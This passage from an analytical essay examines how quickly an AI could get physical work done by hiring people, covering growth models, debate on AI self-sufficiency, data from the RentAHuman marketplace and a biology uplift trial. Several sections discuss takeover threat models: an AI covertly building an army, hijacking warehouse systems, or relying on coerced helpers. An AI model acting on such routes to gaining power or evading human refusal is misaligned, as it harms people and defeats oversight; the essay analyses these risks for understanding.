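All these calculations describe what an economy could do if its owners and governments chose to grow that fast. Grilo (2026) comments in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely one is.

Even very fast economic growth would barely shorten some waits. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could build a large factory in three to six months. Tesla's human builders took 168 days, about five and a half months, to build its Shanghai factory. So in an economy that doubled every year, an AI that needed one factory might wait anywhere from about half as long as Tesla did to just as long.

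## The view that the physical world still sets the pace

Sceptics about speed can accept that an AI can hire people, but they argue that it then moves at the speed of those people, of the firms and offices around them, and of the materials they handle. This argument combines three separate claims: people are slow, some physical processes are slow whoever runs them, and people can refuse to help. Delegation helps a good deal with slow people and less with slow processes. It also makes refusal possible, because people can only refuse to help an AI that needs them.

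### Learning on the job

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) class AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change almost everything. They do not expect AI's abilities to stall. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say the effects will come slowly even if the abilities keep improving fast, because there are separate delays while companies turn models into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws change.

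Learning is the stage that matters most for an AI directing physical work. Narayanan says in a set of slides that AI has finished learning from the internet and now "needs to learn by doing". His example is self-driving cars, which took decades. No website describes how a particular factory behaves on a humid day, so the AI has to learn that in the factory, and only as fast as the factory runs.

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee published by the magazine Asterisk, discusses the same example. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, recalls that ten years ago the driverless-taxi company Waymo's software already handled 99 percent of cases correctly. Predicting how long it would take to reach 99.99 percent proved very hard.

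Over a project of 100 steps, that improvement raises the chance that every step succeeds from 37 percent to 99 percent. Proving such reliability is slow too. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one attempt in 10,000 fails, somebody has to observe about 30,000 attempts in a row with no failures. A crew that makes ten attempts a day would need more than eight years to make that many.

Delegation is a good answer to this, because a thousand crews could make the same 30,000 attempts in three days. But a sensible owner would try an AI with an unknown failure rate at a few sites and wait before giving it a thousand. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore depends more on people's caution than on how long each attempt takes.

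Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* says their argument implies that each round of AI progress would have to wait until people had widely deployed the last one. It also gives the counterargument that an AI which became extremely good at one kind of work might pick up general skills and need little feedback elsewhere. That would reduce the number of attempts the AI needs to become good, but not the number a cautious customer wants to see.

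The evidence on adoption is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor note that hardly anyone was using ChatGPT's "thinking" models nearly a year after their release, although using them did not require anyone to build or move anything. Use then rose sharply when OpenAI made GPT-5 choose the model automatically, so a design change removed much of the delay at once.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. A narrower objection seems stronger. The adoption figures describe whole economies, but an AI trying to get one job done needs only one willing firm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves link the slow spread of AI to their argument about jobs and make a different argument about misuse.

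### How fast organisations could go

Another reply is that human organisations work far more slowly than physics allows. Some of the sceptics' own examples support this. Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising. Lee describes Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that bring people lunch at four miles an hour. Six years ago he expected them to be everywhere soon. They still aren't, although he doubts the hardware needed any major breakthrough. He isn't sure exactly why, but suggests a mixture of engineering, maintenance and thin profits.

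A better manager might remove some of these delays, since no law of nature requires them, but many lie outside the organisation the AI would manage. An AI could plan every delivery in a city in a second and still have to wait for the city's permission to put robots on the pavement. Air traffic control is difficult to change because many parties have to change together, and using AI to speed up one of them doesn't make the others reply sooner.

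An AI would also have less room to improve on the best human organisations, which already work fast, than on ordinary firms. Even Binder's robot crews could at best roughly halve the time Tesla took to build its Shanghai factory.

### Weak links

Economists generalize the claim that people are slow. If production needs every task, the scarcest one limits total output, however plentiful the others become. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call such tasks weak links and model the American economy around them.

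The model depends heavily on one number, the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It measures how easily more of one task makes up for a shortage of another. If σ is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of a single task makes output unlimited. If σ is below 1, it doesn't, and Jones and Tonetti mostly use 0.3. Suppose that a group of tasks makes up a share *s* of total costs, and that the economy gets *x* times as much of that group as before. Adding up over all the groups,

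gain in output = [ sum of *s* · *x*^(−(1 − σ)/σ) ]^(−σ/(1 − σ))

When *x* is infinite, the group's term disappears. Jones and Tonetti use this to calculate what would happen if AI did, with infinite productivity, the half of all paid work that people could do remotely at a computer. That work accounts for about a third of the economy. At σ = 0.3, output would rise by only 19 percent (they report 18). At σ = 0.5, it would rise by half, the same as Amdahl's law gives when thinking is a third of the job and becomes infinitely fast.

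Their calculation assumes everyone else's work stays the same, so it omits AI-directed labour. The lower rows of the table add that labour, assuming roughly that manual work and machines each make up another third. Davidson and Hadshar's figure was twelve before they rounded it down to ten.

| Gain in total output | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computer work | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
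| The same, with twice as much manual work | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| The same, with 12 times as much manual work | 1.6 | 2.8 | 9.1 |

At σ = 0.3, even twelve times as much manual work brings only a 1.6-fold total gain, because machines and buildings run short. At 0.75, the gain is close to tenfold. Two people who agree on everything an AI can do and on how well it directs workers could therefore still differ almost sixfold in their estimates of the gain. The higher value is outside the range of 0.1 to 0.5 that Jones and Tonetti use to test their historical findings, but past data can't show how easily an AI would find ways to do without a scarce task.

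Over time, machines can also take over the scarce tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if this happens as it has in the past, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, they calculate that growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. They call the paper preliminary, and its account of past automation relies on ChatGPT's estimates of when industries automated each task. If the true rate of automation was half what those estimates imply, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

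Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) accepts Jones's conclusion for the medium term. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider, and predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of their disagreement to weak links.

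The model has limited relevance to an AI trying to get one thing built, because it describes yearly output rather than how long a job takes. In the model, human labour limits output, and a good enough robot could replace that labour. The model also doesn't imply that physics is what makes a process slow.

### Bodies for an AI

The conversation in Asterisk is mainly about how soon robots could replace that labour. Lee had already argued in *Why I'm not worried about AI taking over the world*, an article for his newsletter Understanding AI, that computers need constant physical care. He wrote that few if any robots could repair overhead power lines or underground cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. An AI that lost its human helpers would soon lose its electricity. Waymo has since weakened his point about driving, though someone still has to unload the truck.

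Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, asks when this dependence will end. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep itself running and growing after every human had died, which would include running the mines, power plants and chip factories as well as the computers. She thinks this will more likely than not be possible within ten years. Lee puts the chance of it happening within 20 years below 10 percent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

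Part of their disagreement is about what today's humanoid robots lack. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of them a year, but they aren't very useful. Cotra suspects that poor control limits them more than poor bodies do. If she is right, better AI would make existing robots much more capable. Lee points to the hand, with its many touch sensors and fine movements, and says it is easier for a robot to dance than to pick something up without crushing it.

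*The AI industrial explosion part 5* supports Cotra's view for most machines, comparing an AI to a person who can operate a machine passably within hours and proficiently within months. It says the hardest case is the one Lee raises, dexterous work, because this needs very quick corrections and the large models that supply the judgement are too slow to make them.

Lee also worries that robots break. He imagines one that goes back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. If companies made 10,000 humanoids this year and doubled production every year, they would have made 10 million in ten years. But if each robot lasted only a week and nobody repaired it, reaching 10 million working robots would take about 17 years, by which time companies would have made a billion. Durability alone could explain much of the difference between a ten-year forecast and a twenty-year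 one.

An AI could use cameras and earpieces to direct people in physical work that robots can't yet do. Cotra asks whether a thousand unskilled people working this way could keep an AI population going long before robots could do so alone. Lee agrees that AI-directed people could do this at least a decade before robots alone, but he thinks it would take tens of millions of them. Even if a robot does 99 percent of a job, someone has to be on site to do the rest, and a person in Taiwan can't do that at a mine in Chile.

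Better automation does little to reduce the number of people needed on standby. Suppose that 100,000 sites around the world each need one person within reach day and night. At 40 hours a week per person, that takes 420,000 people, even if each site has only an hour of work a week. An AI could manage with fewer by having travelling repairers cover several sites each, but then every breakdown would stop work until a repairer arrived.

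Another advantage of hiring people over replacing them is that an AI can ask them what they know. Lee thinks that if all the employees of the world's chip factories vanished and left the textbooks behind, restarting the factories could take decades, because workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra expects that companies would train AI on this knowledge because it would be profitable, or that AI would relearn it by trial and error.

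### Work nobody can hurry

Lee asks whether chip factories would run dramatically faster without people. Cotra expects some speed-up but says the main gain would be more factories. This is an important concession about latency, because the first chip of a new design still has to come from one factory, and adding others doesn't make it arrive sooner.

In the comments on Lee's article, one reader compares AI with the Europeans who reached North America. They had guns because they brought them. Without any modern tools, the commenter says, they would have needed decades to make metal tools, however clever they were. More workers would have helped them dig ore, but they would still have had to make each set of tools before they could use it to make the next.

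The best reply is Yudkowsky's argument that an AI might find a way around the slow process. Cotra takes seriously the possibility that superintelligent systems would direct people and robots in laboratory research and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Such machines might make AI self-sufficient without humanoid robots. Lee grants that enough smart AIs would probably figure something out, but he thinks it might take decades. He compares this to aircraft, which outdo birds in some ways, though nobody can build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch.

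### An AI that people can refuse

In the comments, Lee also answers Karnofsky's argument that AIs could buy the help they need. He supposes an AI has a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers, and asks how it would build an army. He argues that a large factory needs a permit almost anywhere in the developed world, and that local officials will want to meet the chief executive. Skilled recruits will work out what they are building, and some will report it. The AI could build on a deserted island, but it would first need a port and an airport, which might take years, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small hidden workshops could produce light weapons, but not the heavy equipment for a global war.

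This argument is strong when the project is large and alarming, but much weaker when it is ordinary. No one has a reason to report an AI that is building a warehouse, and officials who meet its human representative may well approve the project.

Some commenters reply that people already follow instructions from machines without asking why. Amazon warehouse staff pack the items the system assigns, and drivers follow Google Maps routes. An AI that took over such a system would not have to persuade anyone, at least until somebody noticed. However, it would get only the work that the system already arranges, such as packing existing goods, and making new goods requires much more than that.

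Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander answers that evolution gives no reason to think humans have come near the limit of such skills. Even if the prediction is right, an AI could still have plenty of willing helpers, because a well-paid errand isn't against the worker's interests.

People's refusal to help also gives less protection when an AI needs fewer of them. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI population running takes tens of millions of people. While that is so, an AI needs most of society to cooperate. She warns that if the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a few people who were coerced or glad to help might be enough. She wants researchers to map every step in making and powering AI and track how many people the work takes.

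Refusal also delays an AI that is trying to build something more reliably than one that is trying to do damage. Building requires cooperation at every essential step, so people at any step can delay the project, while doing damage may require cooperation at only one. Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may slow the benefits of AI and speed up its dangers, because breaking a single link, such as the financial system, can be very harmful.

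## How quickly an AI can find people to hire

The invented errand included two hours for a worker to answer an open advertisement, or five minutes to hire one who was already on call. Real figures are harder to find. On RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people, many workers apply but most openings go unfilled. Other projects, some much older than the site, have recruited people in minutes or even seconds.

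### Hiring through RentAHuman

Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp* reproduces the company's guide to its software for AI agents. The software uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI systems to outside tools. A typical hire goes like this:

1. The agent opens an account with a name and an email address. It doesn't need a person's approval, though it can link the account to a human operator.
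2. It searches the profiles by skill, price or name and writes to someone, or it posts a listing with a description, a price and up to 500 places.
3. People apply, and RentAHuman's server can alert the agent's software as each application arrives.
4. The agent accepts one or more applicants.
5. The worker does the job and sends proof.
6. The agent releases the payment or opens a dispute, which freezes the money until an administrator decides. If the agent does nothing, the worker gets paid automatically. In the guide's example this happens two days after the deadline.

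An agent can also skip the applications and assign a job to a named person with one command. With a standard account, that command returns a link to a card-payment page, so the hire may have to wait for a human operator to pay. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman* lists digital currency as another way for agents to pay.

To prevent spam, RentAHuman sends each person at most one notification email every four hours, which adds to the time an agent spends waiting for people. A worker who has just received an email may not learn of a new message for about four hours unless they check the site.

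### Many applicants, few hires

Mehta and Deshkumar collected their 303 listings on 20 February 2026, less than three weeks after the launch. The median pay was $25 per worker. The median listing had 29 applications, and one had 7,815. But the reported fill rate, the share of places filled, was 0.8 percent.

That figure understates the chance that a single errand would find a worker, because listings with hundreds of places weigh so heavily in it. Counting listings is more useful. By status, 39 had a worker assigned and 9 had filled some of their places. Another 37 were marked "completed", but only 2 of those showed a filled place. So about 50 of the 303 listings, or 17 percent, had led to at least one hire. A further 168 were still open, and some may have led to a hire later.

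Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some posters get what they want from applicants and then hire nobody, which could explain some of the 35 "completed" listings with no filled places. One of them applied for a job that consisted of following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot, but nobody accepted the application or paid. This was a single trial, and a poster who had lost interest might also close a listing without filling any places.

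Several of the paper's figures conflict:

| Quantity | One figure | Conflicting figure |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 50,953 | 29,953 |
| Places filled, out of 12,049 | 0.8 percent, or about 96 | 295, or 2.4 percent |
| Abusive listings | 35, adding up the six kinds | 51, in the test of screening rules |
| Listings that need someone on site | 8.3 percent | 14 of 303, or 4.6 percent |

The paper also describes the 295 as listings that were at least partly filled, which can't be right if 168 of the 303 were still open. On either count, about 97 percent or more of the places were empty. The last row matters more here. Its percentage was probably calculated from the 168 open listings, since 14 is 8.3 percent of 168. Only a handful of these jobs required anyone to go to a particular place, so the study is mostly about remote chores and is weak evidence on how soon someone will cross town.

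### Was an AI doing the hiring?

Software submitted 99 of the February listings, or 32.7 percent, through what Mehta and Deshkumar call programmatic channels. The rest came through the web form. The programmatic listings often came in bursts. The median gap between them was 4 minutes, compared with 34 minutes between web form listings. One account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart. Some listings gave a return address that works only on the poster's own computer, which suggests that a program wrote them and nobody checked them.

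However, a programmatic post may not come from an autonomous AI. A person can write a short script that posts 20 listings, and an AI agent may have an operator who approves each listing. The count can also miss posts by autonomous AIs, because an AI that fills in the web form looks like a person.

The site's own labels also don't reliably show whether a human or software posted a listing. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) studied 779 listings collected on 31 May. As Pérez Colomé reported in El País, 87 percent of them were labelled as posted by a human. Another 72 listings, from only 20 displayed names, were labelled as posted by an agent or bot. But in February, 300 of 303 listings were labelled "human", including all 99 that software had submitted. Unless the labelling improved a lot by May, the 87 percent probably includes some posts by software.

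Three-quarters of the listings labelled as an agent's or bot's asked for physical action, compared with 45 percent of those labelled human. If the labels are accurate, this fits the idea that AIs hire people for physical work. YeckehZaare warns that the difference is only a hypothesis because so few posters were behind the 72 listings.

His data also suggest that applicants had become scarcer. Only 52 percent of the listings showed any applications, whereas in February half had 29 or more. The two collections aren't strictly comparable, and posters had already cancelled more than half of the listings in the later one. Still, one might have expected more applications, because the number of registered workers had been rising.

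The proof that listings require may deter some workers from applying. Nearly a third of the May listings asked workers to prove who they were, and more than a third asked for a photo. YeckehZaare scored each listing from 0 to 5 for how much proof it required, and listings with higher scores had slightly fewer applications per place. The difference disappeared once he allowed for how long each listing had been up, so these data don't show that heavy demands for proof put people off, though they still might.

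### Abuse and screening

Mehta and Deshkumar sorted the abusive listings into six kinds:

- account fraud, such as opening email accounts in bulk (8 listings)
- posing as someone else, for example in job interviews (4)
- reconnaissance and verification, such as taking photographs that record their exact location (12)
- buying followers on social media (5)
- getting round the one-time codes that protect logins (1)
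- collecting sign-up bonuses from financial sites (5)

Dubious jobs had no trouble attracting applicants. An offer to open email accounts had 87 applications, the request for help with login codes had 79, and a listing from the poster who wanted an interview stand-in had 72. Some applicants may not have understood what they were applying for. (Who is liable when they go ahead is a separate matter.)

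The researchers also tested seven simple screening rules, which looked for signs such as shared passwords or a large number of places at a low price. Together the rules flagged 52 listings, 51 of them abusive. This probably overstates the rules' accuracy, because Mehta and Deshkumar wrote them after labelling the listings and tested them on the same ones. Posters who knew the rules could also reword their requests. But software can apply such rules instantly, so a market could screen out crude abuse without slowing honest employers.

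### Profiles and workers

Wilkins's *New Site Lets AI Rent Human Bodies* reports that RentAHuman claimed more than 73,000 people for hire two days after its launch, although he could see only 83 profiles. The News' *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks* gives 81,000 workers and about 80 active agents, and mentions reports that few of the workers had connected the digital wallet they needed to receive payment. Wilkins's *Job Board for AI Agents Immediately Overrun With Humans Desperate for Work* reports that the claim had reached 377,000 about a week after his first article. By then job-seekers had filled the board with advertisements for themselves, among them a Swiss architect and somebody who offered to do "anything". The site's front page, *Hire humans for any task*, now claims more than 787,000 profiles.

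A profile takes a few minutes to create and stays up after its owner loses interest. Even if all 787,000 profiles belonged to real people who still wanted work, an employer who needed a parcel collected soon would have to find someone nearby. There is roughly one profile for every 10,000 people in the world, so San Francisco would have about 80 if profiles were spread evenly by population. If one in ten of those 80 people saw a new offer within an hour, and one in ten of those who saw it wanted the job, an average of 0.8 people would take it, and the chance of getting anyone within the hour would be about 55 percent. Both one-in-ten rates are invented, and San Francisco surely has more than its even share of profiles, but even a large worldwide total can leave few people available for a job in a particular place.

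But a shortage of volunteers doesn't explain the best-known failure, the uncollected $40 parcel in San Francisco. The listing had 30 applications after two days, when Wilkins came across it. If those 30 people had been scattered at random over the city's 120 square kilometres, the nearest would have been about a kilometre from the post office.

The applicants may have lived elsewhere, since many people on the site were after remote work, or whoever posted the job may never have picked one. The parcel itself may also have been the problem. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* quotes what looks like the same listing, which was for a registered package, and a post office may not hand one to a stranger. An AI can't do much about where applicants live, but an attentive one would choose a suitable applicant within seconds of one appearing. It could also find out the post office's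 rules and send the right papers.

Workers have also had trouble with the site. TV BUS's *Intenté convertirme en empleado de una IA* describes how a reporter, apparently French, signed up to be hired. None of the reporter's applications succeeded, and only eight new listings had appeared in the previous 24 hours. This is a secondhand account of one person's experience, but it agrees with the Instagram test in February.

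Having so few jobs also slows future hiring. Workers don't keep time free for a site that posts eight jobs a day worldwide, so when a good job does come up, the people who would have taken it are busy. More listings might bring them back, but employers have little reason to post them until workers respond quickly. Ride-hailing companies faced the same problem when they entered a new city, and many paid drivers to be on the road before there were enough passengers.

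RentAHuman is hardly at that stage. Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, a profile by the company's investor, lists a team of three, who are also trying larger jobs such as a laundromat with an AI manager. Its rivals are smaller. YeckehZaare's search in May found one listing on Human Pages and none on GoHireHumans. When he checked again in August, Human Pages had no open listings and GoHireHumans had four.

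### Recruiting in hours, minutes and seconds

In December 2009 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest called the Network Challenge. It put up ten red weather balloons at undisclosed places across the United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won in 8 hours and 52 minutes.

The team's difficulty was that it needed a volunteer near every balloon and didn't know where the balloons would be. Pickard, Pan, Rahwan and colleagues (2011), in *Time-Critical Social Mobilization*, explain how it got round this by paying people to recruit each other. The first person to report a balloon's correct position would get $2,000. Whoever had invited that person would get $1,000, the inviter's own inviter $500, and so on up the chain. However long the chain,

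2,000 + 1,000 + 500 + 250 + … < 4,000

so ten balloons could never cost more than the $40,000 prize. With an ordinary reward, telling a friend about the balloon creates a competitor. Under this scheme, a person in Boston who knew somebody in Texas could earn money by passing the offer on.

The MIT team signed up nearly 4,400 people in about 36 hours before the contest began. A Georgia Tech team, which promised to give the prize to charity, had started weeks earlier and found nine balloons. This suggests that MIT's incentives helped, though the university's name and the press coverage no doubt helped too. A fair measure of latency includes recruitment, which raises the MIT team's time from 9 hours to about 45. DARPA had also announced the contest more than a month ahead, so many people already knew about it. The physical work was tiny, because someone who lived near a balloon had only to look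 up and report it. An AI could use the same scheme to find people who are already in the right place, but the scheme would help less if they then had to spend the day doing something difficult.

Recruitment can be much faster if people are already waiting. In *Crowds in Two Seconds* (2011), Bernstein, Brandt, Miller and colleagues paid half a cent a minute to keep workers available on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers could do other things at their computers until an alert called them back. The researchers could assemble a group this way in about two seconds. In one application, the group picked the best frame from a short video in about ten seconds, fast enough to work as part of a camera.

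AI agents can now buy a similar service from a company called Humwork. Y Combinator's *Humwork* repeats the company's claim that it connects an agent to a human expert in under 30 seconds. The experts give advice by chat, so this is also desk work.

Half a cent a minute comes to 30 cents an hour. People accept that because they are at their desks anyway and can earn money from other tasks while they wait. A courier on call has to stay in the neighbourhood, sober and with a charged phone, and turn down any job that would get in the way. An employer would have to pay a courier much closer to a full wage.

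Valentine, Retelny, To and colleagues (2017), in *Flash Organizations*, recruited skilled freelancers such as designers and programmers from the online marketplace Upwork. Their software defined each job as a role in a team, with set duties and a place in a hierarchy, so it could hire any qualified person without a long round of interviews. Hiring took about a quarter of an hour on average. The teams spent about six weeks on open-ended projects and produced, among other things, a card game and an app for ambulance crews.

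This is better evidence than the balloons for an AI running a project, because the freelancers had to do real work once they were hired. But they could be anywhere in the world, and hiring took only fifteen minutes because Upwork had spent years building a market, with a large number of freelancers who already had profiles, ratings and a way to get paid.

### What a larger market would and wouldn't fix

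A lot of the delay on RentAHuman is because the site is new. Older marketplaces have reduced problems such as employers who never reply, workers who don't check the site, the four-hour gap between emails and the lack of anyone nearby. An AI employer can deal with some of these itself by answering applicants at once and building a reputation for paying.

More workers would also mean shorter trips. If *n* free workers are scattered at random over an area *A*, the nearest is on average about ½√(*A*/*n*) away. In a city the size of San Francisco, that is one kilometre with 30 free workers and half a kilometre with 120. Halving the distance takes four times as many workers, so the time saved soon becomes small compared with the time a worker needs to get ready and find the address.

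A larger market also makes it cheaper to keep workers on call. Suppose that jobs come in at random, that each takes an hour on average, and that the AI wants someone free immediately for at least 95 percent of them. Engineers worked out the mathematics a century ago for telephone lines. If *a* jobs arrive per hour and *n* workers are on shift, the chance that a new job finds them all busy and has to go elsewhere is

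(*a*ⁿ/*n*!) / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ⁿ/*n*!)

The table gives the smallest workforce that keeps this below 5 percent, and the cost at an invented wage of $20 an hour.

| Jobs per hour | Workers on shift | Paid hours per job | Cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | $80 |
| 10 | 15 | 1.5 | $30 |
| 100 | 105 | 1.05 | $21 |

With one job an hour, the AI pays for three hours of waiting for every hour of work, compared with about three minutes if it has a hundred jobs an hour. The 5-minute wait in the hypothetical errand is therefore cheap only for an employer with a lot of work in one city.

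A courier company run by people gets the same advantage if it has a hundred jobs an hour. An AI would do better only if it brought more work to the same place, for instance because thousands of AI agents shared one pool of workers. The AI could also hire the courier company, which may be the quickest way to find a courier.

Some delays would remain in any market, because people who aren't on call have to free up time and decide whether to take the job. They will take longer if the job is strange, risky or far away. Most people can decide quickly whether to collect a parcel for $40, but few would agree within five minutes to spend a month at a remote building site. The AI can reduce reluctance by offering more money, but this doesn't release anyone from a contract with their current employer.

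On a long project, the AI can often avoid hiring delays by recruiting early. If it knows it will need an electrician in three weeks, it can look for one while the builders are putting up the walls. Recruiting then delays the project only when the AI didn't foresee a need. Good planning makes this less common, so an AI may save more time by planning ahead than by replying quickly to applicants.

Planning ahead helps least when something breaks and few people can repair it. An AI that needs advice about a rare machine can search the whole world, and might find 10,000 people who understand it. If it needs one of them to repair the machine in person, it is limited to those nearby. San Francisco has about one ten-thousandth of the world's population, so a city of that size would have one such person on average, and that person may be unavailable.

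## How well an AI can direct the people it hires

A worker who accepts a job within seconds can still set the AI back a day by doing it wrong, and the AI can seldom watch the work being done. Suppose it asks for a photograph of the electricity meter at number 14, and the worker finds two meters there. A careful worker asks which one the AI means before taking the picture. A hurried one photographs the nearer meter, and a dishonest one stays at home and photographs their own. All three pictures show a meter, and the AI may have no way of telling which shows the right one.

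### What checking costs

Checks catch such mistakes, but they take time, so the AI has to decide how often to make them. Take an invented job of ten one-hour steps in which any mistake spoils everything after it. The AI can check once at the end and have the worker start again if something is wrong, or it can check after every step and have the worker redo only that step. Each check takes 15 minutes and always finds the mistake. If *p* is the chance that a step goes wrong, the average times in hours are

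one check at the end = 10.25 / (1 − *p*)¹⁰

a check after every step = 12.5 / (1 − *p*)

| Chance that a step goes wrong | One check at the end | A check after every step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29.4 hours | 13.9 hours |
| 1 percent | 11.3 hours | 12.6 hours |

At a 10 percent error rate, only about a third of attempts at the whole job succeed, so the worker does it almost three times on average. Checking every step halves the total time. With a more reliable worker, such frequent checks take more time than they save.

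An AI that could check instantly through a camera should check every step in both cases, which would cut the totals to 11.1 and 10.1 hours. This is an advantage over a human manager, who can't stand beside a hundred workers at once. But if someone has to travel to the site for each check, and this takes more than about two hours, the AI should check only at the end, even with the careless worker.

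Frequent checks don't help much against dishonesty, because a worker who can fake one photograph can fake ten. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that workers put down a deposit, which they lose if they cheat. Let *w* be the pay, *s* the deposit, *e* the amount of money at which the worker values the effort saved by cheating, and *q* the chance that the AI catches a fake. A worker who cares only about money will do the job honestly if

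*q* ≥ *e* / (*w* + *s*)

If an errand pays $40 and the worker would pay $30 to avoid doing it, the AI has to catch three out of four fakes to make faking not worthwhile. If the worker also puts down an $80 deposit and loses it when caught, catching one in four is enough. But few people would hand $80 to an unknown AI for the chance to earn $40, so a deposit saves time on checking but makes recruiting slower. A good reputation works like a deposit already paid, because cheating would put the worker's future earnings at risk. Tomašev and colleagues warn that workers can also build a good reputation by accepting only easy jobs.

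### What a good handover needs

The same researchers propose that an AI hand over a task only if somebody can check the result, and otherwise keep splitting it until each piece can be checked. They call this contract-first decomposition. For example, two people could disagree about whether a stockroom is tidy, so instead of "Tidy the stockroom" the AI could write "Put the twelve boxes on the top shelf and send a photo."

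The AI and the worker would also agree in advance on the worker's role, the money and materials available, the qualifications required and how often the worker reports back. The worker needs protection, such as compensation if the AI cancels the job, and a way to renegotiate when circumstances change. For an urgent job, the agreement can name a substitute who takes over if the worker misses a deadline. Settling these points takes time at the start, but a worker who knows the spending limit doesn't have to stop and ask.

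Very precise instructions can make workers less likely to report problems. Somebody who knows only that twelve boxes go on the top shelf has no reason to mention that the shelf is bending. Workers may also keep doubts to themselves when their boss obviously knows more than they do, as Tomašev and colleagues warn. An AI should therefore explain the purpose of a job and ask what looks wrong, especially before an irreversible step.

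For a quick, simple job with little at stake, all this preparation could take more effort than the job is worth. It makes more sense for larger projects, where it matters how many people one manager can direct. Management researchers call this number the *span of control*. An AI that can hold a thousand conversations at once should have a much wider span than a person, although Tomašev and colleagues point out that a central AI coordinator can also become a bottleneck. Their framework is a proposal based on research about human organisations, so it doesn't show how much rework a good handover would prevent.

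### Beginners with an AI adviser

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that directly tested whether AI advice helps people with difficult physical work. The trial took place in a biology laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. The researchers wanted to know whether AI could help beginners acquire skills that could be misused.

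The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants attempted five laboratory tasks, three of which formed a core sequence. They received safety training but no instruction in the work itself, and had to find out for themselves which materials to use. The control group of 76 people could search the internet but had no access to AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

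| Share who succeeded | With AI and internet | With internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence of three tasks | 5.2 percent | 6.6 percent |
| Growing cells | 68.8 percent | 55.3 percent |
| Growing cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7 percent | 62.5 percent |

The first row comes from only nine people, four with AI and five without. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 40 percent would succeed with AI and 19 percent without. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence that AI didn't turn beginners into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, but weak evidence that AI made no difference.

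After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from a moderate handicap to a large benefit, although a benefit is more likely. The researchers also recorded how far people got in the tasks. For 21 of the 22 recorded steps, a larger share of the AI group reached that step.

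The evidence on speed is mixed. People with AI grew their cells about six days sooner on average, but this measure counts everyone who never succeeded as if they had succeeded at the end of the study. Part of the difference is therefore due to more people succeeding rather than people succeeding faster. The other tasks showed no clear difference in time.

People with AI placed their first orders for materials sooner than people without it, but they chose the right materials about as often. The models frequently gave wrong answers when a task needed specific DNA sequences or materials, and beginners were unlikely to notice. If the materials are wrong, the time saved by ordering early is lost to a slow experiment that fails.

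### An adviser who can't see the work

The AI in this trial was an adviser, and participants decided when to consult it. They sent an average of 23 messages a day, and 40 percent of participants never uploaded a picture. If somebody handled a sample badly and didn't realise it, the AI had no way to find out. This arrangement is very different from the constant camera guidance that Davidson and Hadshar imagine.

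Constant supervision might help most with skills that are hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows good technique. An AI that watched could also point out how the worker's movements differed from it. But watching the worker would not have corrected the wrong DNA sequences, because those mistakes came from the AI.

Within the AI group, people who used the models heavily were also not significantly more likely to grow their cells successfully than those who used them little. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know which questions to ask. An AI supervisor that decided when to speak would remove some of this difficulty. That is a reason to expect supervision to help more than advice, but the trial didn't test supervision.

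The models are also old. Participants had systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 for most of the study, and GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Later models may make fewer of the mistakes that misled beginners. We can't tell from this trial how much that would improve the results, because some of the difficulty came from people's manual skills and how they used the advice.

### Trained staff who follow an AI's plan

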